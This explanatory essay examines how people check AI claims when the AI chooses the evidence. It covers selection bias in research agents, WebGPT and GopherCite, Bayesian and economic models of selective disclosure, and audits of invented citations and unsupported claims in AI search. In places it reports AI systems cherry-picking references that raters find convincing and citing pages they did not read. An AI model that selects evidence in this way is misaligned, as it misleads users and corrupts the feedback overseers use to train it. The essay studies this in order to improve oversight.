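# Human Checking of AI Claims When the AI Selects the Evidence

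## What is a person checking when an AI supplies the evidence?

Many AI systems now cite sources for what they write. A chatbot with web search puts links beside its sentences, and a research agent, which runs many searches on its own, may write a report that cites dozens of pages. The links let a person check an answer without starting the research from scratch. But the system that made the claim also chose the sources, so it is unclear how much confidence a person should gain when the claim passes a check against them.

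### From question to checker

When someone asks a question, the AI system searches, reads some of what it finds, and selects which evidence to show and in what order. It draws this selection from an evidence pool, which is everything relevant that it could have shown, such as a whole document or all the pages its search returned. It then states a claim and presents the selection alongside it. The checker, a person or sometimes a weaker AI, must decide whether the claim is right from only the claim and the selection.

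*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces a research agent to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the text of a page. The agent searches and fetches until it stops, then writes its report from what it has gathered. The system usually writes the queries too. Google describes a step called "query fan-out", in which a model turns one question into several related searches. For example, a person who asks how to fix a weedy lawn may get results for "best herbicides for lawns".

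A link also does not mean that the system read the page behind it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that when several models received identical search results, the share of questions they answered from the snippets alone ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across models.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far search ranking can shift the evidence an AI selects. The researchers ran a public research agent on 36 questions, each with a fixed pool of documents. Every document had a score between −1 and +1 for which side of the question it favoured and how strongly. The search tool ranked supporting documents first in half of the runs and opposing ones first in the other half. The average score of the first two documents the agent picked differed by 0.58 between the two rankings, although the pool was identical. In 49% of runs, that average fell in a different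 category (for, against or neutral) from the average of the whole pool. Two documents is a very short search, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a long report. However, the effect continued into later searches. By the fourth search, the agent was issuing different queries in 64% of the paired runs because it had read different things. A report from either run could cite its documents accurately, and Xiao and colleagues point out that inspecting the report alone would not reveal where the slant came from.

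Selection is not a fault in itself, because a checker with limited time wants a system to leave things out. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), three AI systems reviewed the same 102 articles. Claude cited 79 of them and covered all 18 that the researchers considered substantial. Codex covered 13 of the 18 with only 27 citations, and one of the two human reviewers ranked its review first. Selection becomes cherry-picking when it favours one conclusion by leaving out relevant evidence against it, and the resulting list can look exactly like one that omits only less important material.

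### Three trials out of ten

Suppose a person asks an AI whether a certain drug prevents migraines. Ten trials of the drug exist. The AI answers that it works and cites three of them, each with a link and a short passage reporting fewer attacks. The person might ask four different things:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Was anything important left out?
4. Who wrote the source, and why?

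A person can check that a cited source exists by clicking the link. Checking that it supports the claim takes longer, but they can still do it by reading. A passage supports a claim when, read in context, it gives good reason to accept the claim. If the claim is about a drug, the person checks whether the trial tested that drug on the same kind of patients and found what the AI reported. Someone without medical training may get this wrong, but most of the information they need is in the source.

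Reading more carefully does not reveal omissions, however, because the AI could show these three trials, with the same passages, whether all ten trials found a benefit or only these three did. Seeing the other seven trials, or at least knowing that they exist, would help.

A person can usually check only part of a source's authorship from the source itself. A trial report normally names its authors and often its funder, but it rarely explains why this result was published when another was not. A web page may give no reliable sign of who is behind it. The person generally has to look elsewhere for the missing information.

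Something close to this example happens in practice. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put 20 medical questions to three chatbots and compared the cited studies with those in matching Cochrane reviews, for which experts search systematically for every eligible trial. Across 720 answers, the average answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the experts had included. The average was 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63.1% for ChatGPT. Invented references were rare. The researchers could match 7,676 citations to a study, while 23 led to no real publication. A reader who checked only whether the cited studies existed would therefore have found little wrong with the answers, even though they typically left out more than half of the experts' evidence.

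The omissions do not show that the answers were slanted. The prompts were for individual studies, not every study, and Liu and colleagues did not examine whether the missing trials had opposite results. But the chatbots omitted smaller trials more often. After adjustment for publication year, citation rate and open access, each doubling of a trial's size was associated with 50% higher odds that a chatbot would cite it. Preferring large trials may be sensible, but someone reading a single answer could not tell that the chatbot had this preference.

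The published evidence can also be skewed before an AI selects from it. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 antidepressant trials in the files of the US drug regulator, the FDA. The regulator considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with fewer than half of the others. Several of the published negative trials were reported with unfavourable outcomes omitted, switched or described favourably. Only four of the 77 published trials were unambiguously reported as finding the drug no better than placebo. Positive trials were also cited about three times as often as negative ones. Even an AI that sampled this literature fairly would give a checker a much more favourable picture than the regulator had. The researchers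 could see the difference because companies had to register their trials with the FDA in advance, which left a list of trials that did not depend on what was later published.

An AI's selection of evidence can make a claim look worse as well as better. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When a second model searched the sections that Claude had read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. So a checker who finds a quotation inadequate has learned something about the selection but perhaps little about the claim.

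### Where the arrangement occurs

The familiar cases are search answers and research reports with citations, but people also check evidence supplied by an AI when developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and developers train the AI to produce outputs that score well. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that this depends on people judging outputs accurately, since otherwise training may reward outputs that only look good. When an output comes with its own references, the rater is a checker in the sense described above. The rater's mistakes matter more than an ordinary reader's because they affect what the model learns. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches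 the web and picks out quotations for human raters to read, so an AI selects the evidence people use to judge an AI's output.

Their work belongs to scalable oversight, the search for methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making good use of limited amounts of human oversight, while Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. If the only shortage is time, a rater could in principle read all ten migraine trials, but a rater who lacks the skill to assess them might read them all and still not know what to conclude. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls the resulting difficulty a "dependency trap", in which people most want AI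 help where human judgment is weak, yet need human judgment to know whether the help is reliable.

Researchers study the problem in experiments where the checker is called the judge. In consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question the AI. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. In both, the judge may have to rely on quotations that an AI picked from a text the judge has not read. This is mostly laboratory work so far, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

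### WebGPT and GopherCite

The builders of two systems from 2021 and 2022 developed the idea of having a model supply references so that people can grade its answers. Both systems are now outdated, but they remain useful to know about because their builders described the weakness of this arrangement at the outset.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. Each time it quoted a passage, the software stored the extract with the page's title and domain. When it finished browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored extracts. It learned to use the browser by imitating human demonstrators, who had used it to answer about 6,000 questions. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a reward model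 learned to predict which answers they preferred. The best version drafted 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred those answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

The references were meant to help the raters. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do independent research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. Raters had to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They could also grade how trustworthy each reference was, so the process took some account of who wrote it, but training used only the final overall comparison. Raters were never asked about material the model had found but not quoted.

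Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They reported early signs of this, chiefly that the model tended to accept whatever assumptions a question contained. That seems rather weak evidence of cherry-picking, since the tendency could have come from GPT-3 without any pressure to please raters, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it. In its announcement of the system, OpenAI also predicted that citing sources would eventually not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy.

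*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google Search, read the results, and produced a short answer with a verified quotation, meaning one that software has matched word for word to the source text. To ensure the match, the system let the model produce only text that occurred in the retrieved document once it had opened a quotation.

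In the accompanying announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), Menick and colleagues illustrated the gain with the question of how often Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Plain Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but the 1936 date was false. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted Wikipedia. Some current products also guarantee that quotations come from the source. Anthropic offers developers a feature that splits documents into sentences and ties the model's claims to them. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, software extracts the cited text, so every citation points to a real place in the documents supplied. Not every tool has this guarantee, and Google's NotebookLM altered seven quotations in the test with 102 articles.

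People still had to make a harder judgment than whether the words matched. GopherCite's raters decided whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They judged from only the quotation and the title of its page. Menick and colleagues deliberately withheld the full document from the reward model too, so that it would have the same information as a human user. Both the raters and the reward model could therefore give full marks to a quotation that misrepresented the rest of its page.

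Raters found 80% of the best model's answers both plausible and supported on factual questions that people had typed into Google, and 67% on requests for explanations from a Reddit forum. Menick and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of those answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan exactly from a real source.

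Some of that gap comes from how raters understood their instructions. Their comments suggest that they knew the claim was not literally true, and Menick and colleagues thought that more attention to such cases could narrow the gap. They thought a deeper cause was that a system that must quote something is at a disadvantage when the truth is too obvious for anyone to have written it down. Hardly any page states, for example, that Red Bull does not make wings grow. Claims about absence are similarly hard to support, since no short quotation can establish that no US president was ever an AI researcher.

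They also acknowledged that a verified quotation does not rule out cherry-picking. A study can seem convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. Like the WebGPT team, they suggested debate as a remedy, in which a second AI looks for evidence against the claim.

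## How much is evidence worth when an interested party chose it?

A checker who knows how a system picked its evidence can calculate how much to discount it. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability when new evidence arrives. The checker estimates how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false, then divides the first number by the second. The result multiplies the odds the checker started with:

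odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the checker's confidence in the claim. The hard part is describing the evidence correctly. For example, "three studies favour the claim" is incomplete, because the checker also knows that the system chose to show those three.

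### Ten studies, three on display

Suppose the ten studies of the migraine drug are independent. Each study favours the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Before seeing any of them, the checker thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, so the starting odds are 1 to 1.

Suppose first that the checker draws three studies at random and all three favour the claim. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 if the claim is true and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 if it is false. The ratio is about 5.4, so the odds that the claim is true become 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%.

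Now suppose that the system reads all ten studies and shows three favourable ones whenever it finds at least three. The checker sees the same three studies as before but learns only that the pool contains at least three favourable ones. The chance of this is 0.998 if the claim is true and 0.833 if it is false, because ten studies that each have a 40% chance of favouring the claim will usually include at least three that do. The ratio of these chances is 1.2, so the probability that the claim is true rises only from 50% to about 55%.

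With thirty studies in the pool, the system could find three favourable ones for a false claim more than 99.99% of the time. The display would then look the same whether or not the drug worked, so the checker should remain almost exactly 50% confident that it works.

Learning how many of the ten studies were favourable makes a much larger difference. The probability that exactly four would be favourable is 0.037 if the claim is true and 0.251 if it is false. Learning that this was the count lowers the claim's probability to about 13%, even if the checker finds no fault in the three studies shown.

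| What the checker learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Resulting belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three studies drawn at random are all favourable | 0.343 | 0.064 | 84% |
| The system could find three favourable studies among ten | 0.998 | 0.833 | 55% |
| The system could find three favourable studies among thirty | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 50% |
| At least six of the ten studies are favourable | 0.850 | 0.166 | 84% |
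| Exactly four of the ten studies are favourable | 0.037 | 0.251 | 13% |

Selection misleads the checker less when the display covers most of the pool. If the system shows seven favourable studies out of ten whenever it can, the checker should reach about 92%, compared with 98% if the seven were chosen at random.

The checker often does not know how the system chose the studies. Someone who initially considers a random draw and cherry-picking equally likely should end at about 60%, much nearer to the 55% for cherry-picking than to the 84% for a random draw, because three favourable studies in a row are themselves a sign of cherry-picking. A system that looks for three favourable studies will find them about 92% of the time, while a random draw produces them about 20% of the time.

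The row for "at least six" describes a more honest system. It makes the claim only when most of the studies favour it, and then shows three of them. The checker can be as confident as after a random draw, but all that confidence comes from trusting the system's rule for deciding what to claim, not from reading the three studies.

Courts face a version of this problem when a litigant decides which documents to produce. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) finds that genuine evidence may mislead when the litigant's private information is strong enough relative to what the evidence suggests at face value. An AI that has read ten studies and shows three is in a similar position to the litigant.

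### How scepticism can force disclosure

So far the system could show only three studies. If it can show as many as it likes, a sceptical checker can learn a lot from what is missing. For example, the checker may know that there are ten studies, that the system has read them all, and that it would show every favourable one. If it shows only three, the checker can infer that the other seven are unfavourable, and the probability of the claim drops to about 4%. A system with four favourable studies therefore has reason to show all four.

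Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may say nothing or use a vague label such as "at least three apples", but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

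Suppose that buyers begin by assuming that an unlabelled box holds about 50 apples.

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples gain by labelling their boxes, so they do.
2. Unlabelled boxes now hold 50 apples or fewer, and buyers reduce their estimate to about 25.
3. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now gain by labelling theirs, which lowers the estimate for unlabelled boxes again.
4. This continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

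Vague labels fail for the same reason. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman showed that the argument works even for a monopolist the buyer will never meet again, because the buyer's suspicion is enough without a rival to expose the seller.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who could conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but not misreport them. The buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom noted that this depends on a strong assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

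Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the salesman reports the most favourable observations that fit within the limit, and the buyer assumes that the hidden ones are no better than the worst one shown. This assumption is useful when results come in many grades, because if the worst result shown is mediocre, the hidden ones must be mediocre or worse. It does not help with the ten studies, because every study shown is simply "favourable" and the hidden ones could have found anything.

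### When the sender might not have the evidence

Unravelling also fails if the sender, the party with the evidence, might have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors cannot distinguish a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast. Managers with good enough news disclose it, while those with worse news stay silent because investors may think they have no forecast.

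To see how large this effect can be, suppose that every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely, and that half the sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove it. Uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average, so silence is weaker evidence of a low count. Sellers who know that they have 41 apples or fewer do best by staying silent, and a buyer who understands this should expect about 41 apples in an unlabelled box. If nine in ten sellers have counted, the only ones among them who stay silent are those with 23 apples or fewer. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms also withhold less when investors are more likely to find out whether the firm has received information.

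*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) extends the problem to senders with large data sets whose size the reader does not know. Gao notes that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. A sender with disappointing data can drop observations until the rest look like a smaller, complete data set that supports a better conclusion. This benefits senders with a lot of data, while the reader's suspicion hurts those with little data or a truly good case. If the reader knows how much data the sender has, senders again disclose everything.

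Including some contrary evidence does not prove that a selection is fair. A system with four favourable and six unfavourable studies could drop four of the unfavourable ones and present the remaining six as a mixed but encouraging literature. A checker who assumed those six were the only studies would judge the claim about 70% likely to be true, but would judge it 13% likely after seeing all ten.

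### Competition between senders

A rival sender can make up for what the reader does not know. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986, in Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, that the full truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants the reader to know it. That sender has both a reason and the evidence to correct a reader who is about to reach a wrong conclusion. With the ten studies, one advocate would show the four favourable ones and an opponent would show the six unfavourable ones. The reader could count them and arrive at 13% without guessing at anyone's motives. Proposals for debate between AI systems rely on similar reasoning.

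In their 1985 working paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts were more guarded about competition in general. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the reader is well informed and thinks strategically, as Grossman's buyer does. If the reader lacks either quality, competition is generally not enough. It helps such readers most when the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two salesmen who both want the customer to buy something may have no reason to mention a defect that their products share.

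Limits on space also weaken competition. Suppose each side may show only three studies, and shows three that support its position whenever it can. After seeing three favourable and three unfavourable studies, the reader no longer has a one-sided impression, but knows only that the pool contains between three and seven favourable studies. The probability of the claim is then about 43%, close to where it started.

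The opponent could instead argue that the other side is withholding relevant information. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modeled a court where two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. They found that letting one side make this argument led to worse judgments unless there were suitable safeguards.

### When selected evidence is better than random evidence

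Selection does not always harm a reader who knows about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compared the highest results from a large pool with the same number drawn at random, and found that which set is more useful depends on the distribution of the data. When each result equals the true value plus an error that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the selected results are always more useful.

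Suppose each study's estimate of an effect is right on average, with a typical error of 1 unit. The highest of ten estimates is too high by 1.54 units on average, but it varies around that average by only about 0.59 units. A reader who knows it is the highest of ten can subtract 1.54 and get an estimate about as precise as the mean of three randomly chosen studies.

The correction depends on knowing the size of the pool. A reader who takes the best of ten results at face value will overestimate the effect by 1.54 units on average. A reader who corrects for a pool of ten when there were actually a hundred results will still overestimate it by almost 1 unit on average.

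Selection can also help when studies give only a yes or no, if favourable results are rare. Suppose a study favours a true claim with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.02. A reader who sees one random study can judge the claim correctly about 59% of the time. If the system shows its best study out of ten, this rises to 85%, because the system will usually find a favourable study if the claim is true and usually fail to find one if it is false. If the system chooses from a hundred studies, accuracy falls to 57%, because even a false claim will probably have at least one favourable study. In the original ten-study example, favourable studies are common, and selection reduces accuracy from the start. The reader would be right 72% of the time after three random studies but only 58% of the time after the system's best three.

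The University of Copenhagen's research summary, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, compares evidence chosen by an interested party to an exam in which candidates choose their questions from a larger batch. A good answer to a chosen question is weaker evidence of ability than a good answer to a random one, but a bad answer is strong evidence of a weak candidate. In a 2017 draft of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues found that selection can harm the reader when the data have thick tails (extreme results are fairly common). The best result in a large pool may then be a fluke, and so weak evidence of the true effect.

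### Do people treat silence as bad news?

All of these results assume that readers reason correctly about what they have not seen. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, since their expectations about receivers were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

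*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the ten-study example than the previous one, which was about hiding information. The sender saw the true state and a pool of imperfect signals about it, and could reveal a limited number of those signals but not invent any. The receiver then guessed the state. Senders wanted the guess to be high, while receivers wanted it to be accurate. The six versions combined a limit of one or three signals with a pool that was no larger than the limit or contained 10 or 50 signals.

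When the pool was no larger than the limit, senders often hid unfavourable signals. With larger pools, they rarely needed to, because they could fill the available space with favourable ones. Receivers rightly became more sceptical as the pool grew, but their guesses were still too high in all six versions. Their errors were similar in size whether senders concealed evidence or selected it, and smaller when senders did neither. Selection caused more error overall because it was far more common.

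Farina and colleagues told everyone the size of the evidence pool, so mistaken beliefs about its size cannot explain the errors. People who do not know how much evidence exists might well do worse, but the experiment did not test this.

A minority of the senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", showed their best signals when the true state was high but not when it was low. Their behavior made the displays more informative than the theory predicts. An AI system that behaved this way would resemble the more honest system in the table, and a checker could learn more from its selection than the 55% figure implies.

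The findings also imply that a disclosure rule requiring exactly three pieces of evidence would have little effect when the pool is large, since senders already show three. Farina and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a direct ban on selection, because selection is hard to detect.

When a sender discloses one fact, people may not become more suspicious about another that the sender withholds. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They did so partly because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed only one, but the receivers did not become more sceptical.

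### Which assumptions fit an AI system?

Unravelling depends on the assumption that senders cannot fabricate evidence. This assumption fits reasonably well when software copies quotations from real documents, as in GopherCite, but most of the other assumptions behind unravelling fit badly.

The reader of a research report rarely knows the size of the evidence pool. On a broad question, the pool may be so large that many real studies support even a false claim. If the system is cherry-picking, the thirty-study row is then a better guide than the ten-study row. A checker who could draw from the pool at random would avoid this problem.

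The checker also cannot be sure what the system has read. If a medical chatbot's answer leaves out a study, the chatbot may never have found it. Dye's model describes this situation, which makes extreme scepticism unreasonable as well as difficult, because a checker who assumed that every missing study was unfavourable would reject many true claims.

It is also unclear whether an AI system has an interest in the way a salesman does. The probability calculation does not depend on the answer, because it uses only the system's rule for selecting evidence. A system that simply favours the top search results can leave a checker with the same unbalanced evidence as one trained to persuade.

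Unravelling depends on the sender's incentives, however. Grossman's seller labels the box because an unlabelled one would sell for less. An AI system would face similar pressure only if its developers penalised omissions in training, or if users abandoned systems that left things out. WebGPT's raters could not apply that pressure, since they never saw what the model had found and left unquoted. Ordinary users seldom learn what was left out either, so they do not get the repeated feedback that might teach them to be more sceptical.

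## Do the cited sources exist and support the claims?

A reader cannot see what an AI left out, but can open the sources it cited. Some of those sources may not exist, and others may not support the claim. Invented sources now seem rare in answers from systems that search the web, but unsupported claims are common. Two 2026 audits of the same Google feature found that 11% and 53% of claims were unsupported, and much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers counted.

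### Invented references

In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries on 12 November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves.

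Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which, with some exceptions, a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore misses fake citations that nobody noticed. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that Charlotin has seen fewer hallucination cases this year and attributes the drop to greater awareness and better models.

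The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule on 18 September 2026 for filings prepared with generative AI. A person would have to confirm that every cited authority exists, that the quotations are accurate, and that the citations and legal analysis are reliable, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit went ahead and published its new rules on 20 November, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules*. A judge can strike a filing that breaks the AI rule, treat the affected issue as waived, or dismiss the appeal.

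Peer reviewers have let invented references through too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero, an AI detection company, used software to flag references it could not find online, and its staff then confirmed 100 of them as probable inventions. They appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a higher estimate, that about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and a computer security conference in 2025 contained at least two likely inventions. The estimates may differ because the researchers wanted different levels of certainty before counting a reference as invented, since a garbled reference to a real paper can look much like a fake one.

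Invented references increased at the conferences researchers have followed over time. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

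Anyone who looks up an invented source has a good chance of catching it. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested whether an AI could do this checking for courts. They planted faults in legal excerpts, mostly from real briefs that predate ChatGPT, and let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web.

| Planted fault | Share that GPT-5 caught |
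|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| The quoted words do not appear in the case | 82.6% |
| The case does not stand for the stated legal point | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low mainly because free databases often omit the official page numbers. A database lookup can find the faults in the top two rows, but finding the rest requires the text of the court's opinion.

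AI systems that search the web now mostly cite sources that exist. In the comparison of medical chatbots with Cochrane reviews, for example, almost every citation led to a real publication. People still have to compare each claim with its source, which takes longer than confirming that the source exists.

### How a support audit works

Researchers usually automate this comparison, in three steps:

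1. A model splits the answer into single factual claims.
2. Software downloads the pages that the answer cites.
3. A model compares each claim with those pages and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed.

They then check a sample of the labels by hand.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they submitted 55,393 trending searches from the United States and received 7,583 overviews, which cited a median of eight pages each. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared each of the 98,020 claims it could check with the text of every page its overview cited.

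The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims and did not address 7.0%. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims, and cited pages disagreed with each other about another 1.4%. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around the Moon. Another stated that the ticket site AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentioned AXS.

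The fault rate was 11% per claim, but the median overview contained 12 claims, so most overviews had at least one fault. Only 41.9% had support for every claim.

Some of these faults came from the audit itself. The software did not download social media or video pages, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the time Google wrote the overview and the time the software fetched the page, which is the main reason the audit found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category.

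Other choices made the overviews look better. A claim counted as supported if any cited page backed it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. A reader who clicked only that link might therefore find more faults. Two annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled labels, and both of the model's errors favored Google. However, the annotators judged each claim against the references the model had matched to it, so they may have missed relevant passages that the model had also missed.

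### Why the medical audit found far more faults

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audited the same feature in September 2026 with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers used a small model called HallOumi to compare the cited statements with their sources. Of the 12,175 statements it could score, it rated 52.9% as unsupported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. A fifth of all the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

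Health as a subject does not explain the difference. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, health had the highest support rate of any category, at 94.8%, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

Part of the unsupported share arises because the grader, HallOumi, was stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, human coders rated 67% as supported and HallOumi rated 54% as supported. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that the sources supported 56.7% of the scorable statements, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which still leaves about 43% unsupported.

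The fault rate also depends on the unit scored. Xu and colleagues scored single claims, while Agnoli and colleagues scored whole statements, which can contain several. Suppose a statement makes three claims, each with an independent 89% chance of being supported. All three will be supported only about 70% of the time, so an 11% fault rate for claims becomes about 30% for statements. The medical audit also compared each statement with only the pages cited for it, not with every page in the overview.

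The questions probably contribute too. HealthBench questions averaged 44 words, whereas three-quarters of the trending searches had three words or fewer. In the medical audit, support was only slightly lower for complex questions (46.3%) than for simple ones (52.2%), so difficulty seems to be a modest factor. But when Oumi, HallOumi's developer, used HallOumi to evaluate AI Overviews itself, it found 67% of statements supported. With the same grader, the choice of questions seems to have made a difference of up to 20 points.

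The treatment of unreadable pages has the opposite effect. Agnoli and colleagues set aside a claim if its support might have been on a page they could not read. Xu and colleagues counted such claims as not addressed, which raised the fault rate they reported. If both teams had used the same rule, their results would probably have been even further apart.

For a short factual search, about one claim in ten might lack support in any of the cited pages. For a detailed medical question, perhaps four in ten cited statements may go beyond the pages attached to them. These are rough figures for one product, but other audits have found similar problems. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers. It found that even for a top system with web access, about 30% of claims were not supported by the sources it cited, and only a little over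 half of answers were fully supported. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Models still hallucinate when given the right document. Hobbs and Hinson report results from a leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that tests models on summarising a document they are given. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, which was 18 months old, had a lower rate than all four.

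### Are the cited sites more or less credible?

A claim may match its source and still be wrong because the source is poor. Researchers disagree about whether AI search makes this more likely. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets, they found that AI search cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search.

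Xu and colleagues reached the opposite result. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites; Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.41. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. The choice of ratings does not seem to explain the disagreement, because the sites cited in AI Overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues switched to Media Bias/Fact Check.

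The choice of ordinary results for comparison better explains at least part of the gap. Half of the links on the first page led to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14% of the links in the overviews, and this lowered the first page's average. The overviews' sites scored slightly worse than the top three results alone (0.736 versus 0.753) and almost the same as the top five.

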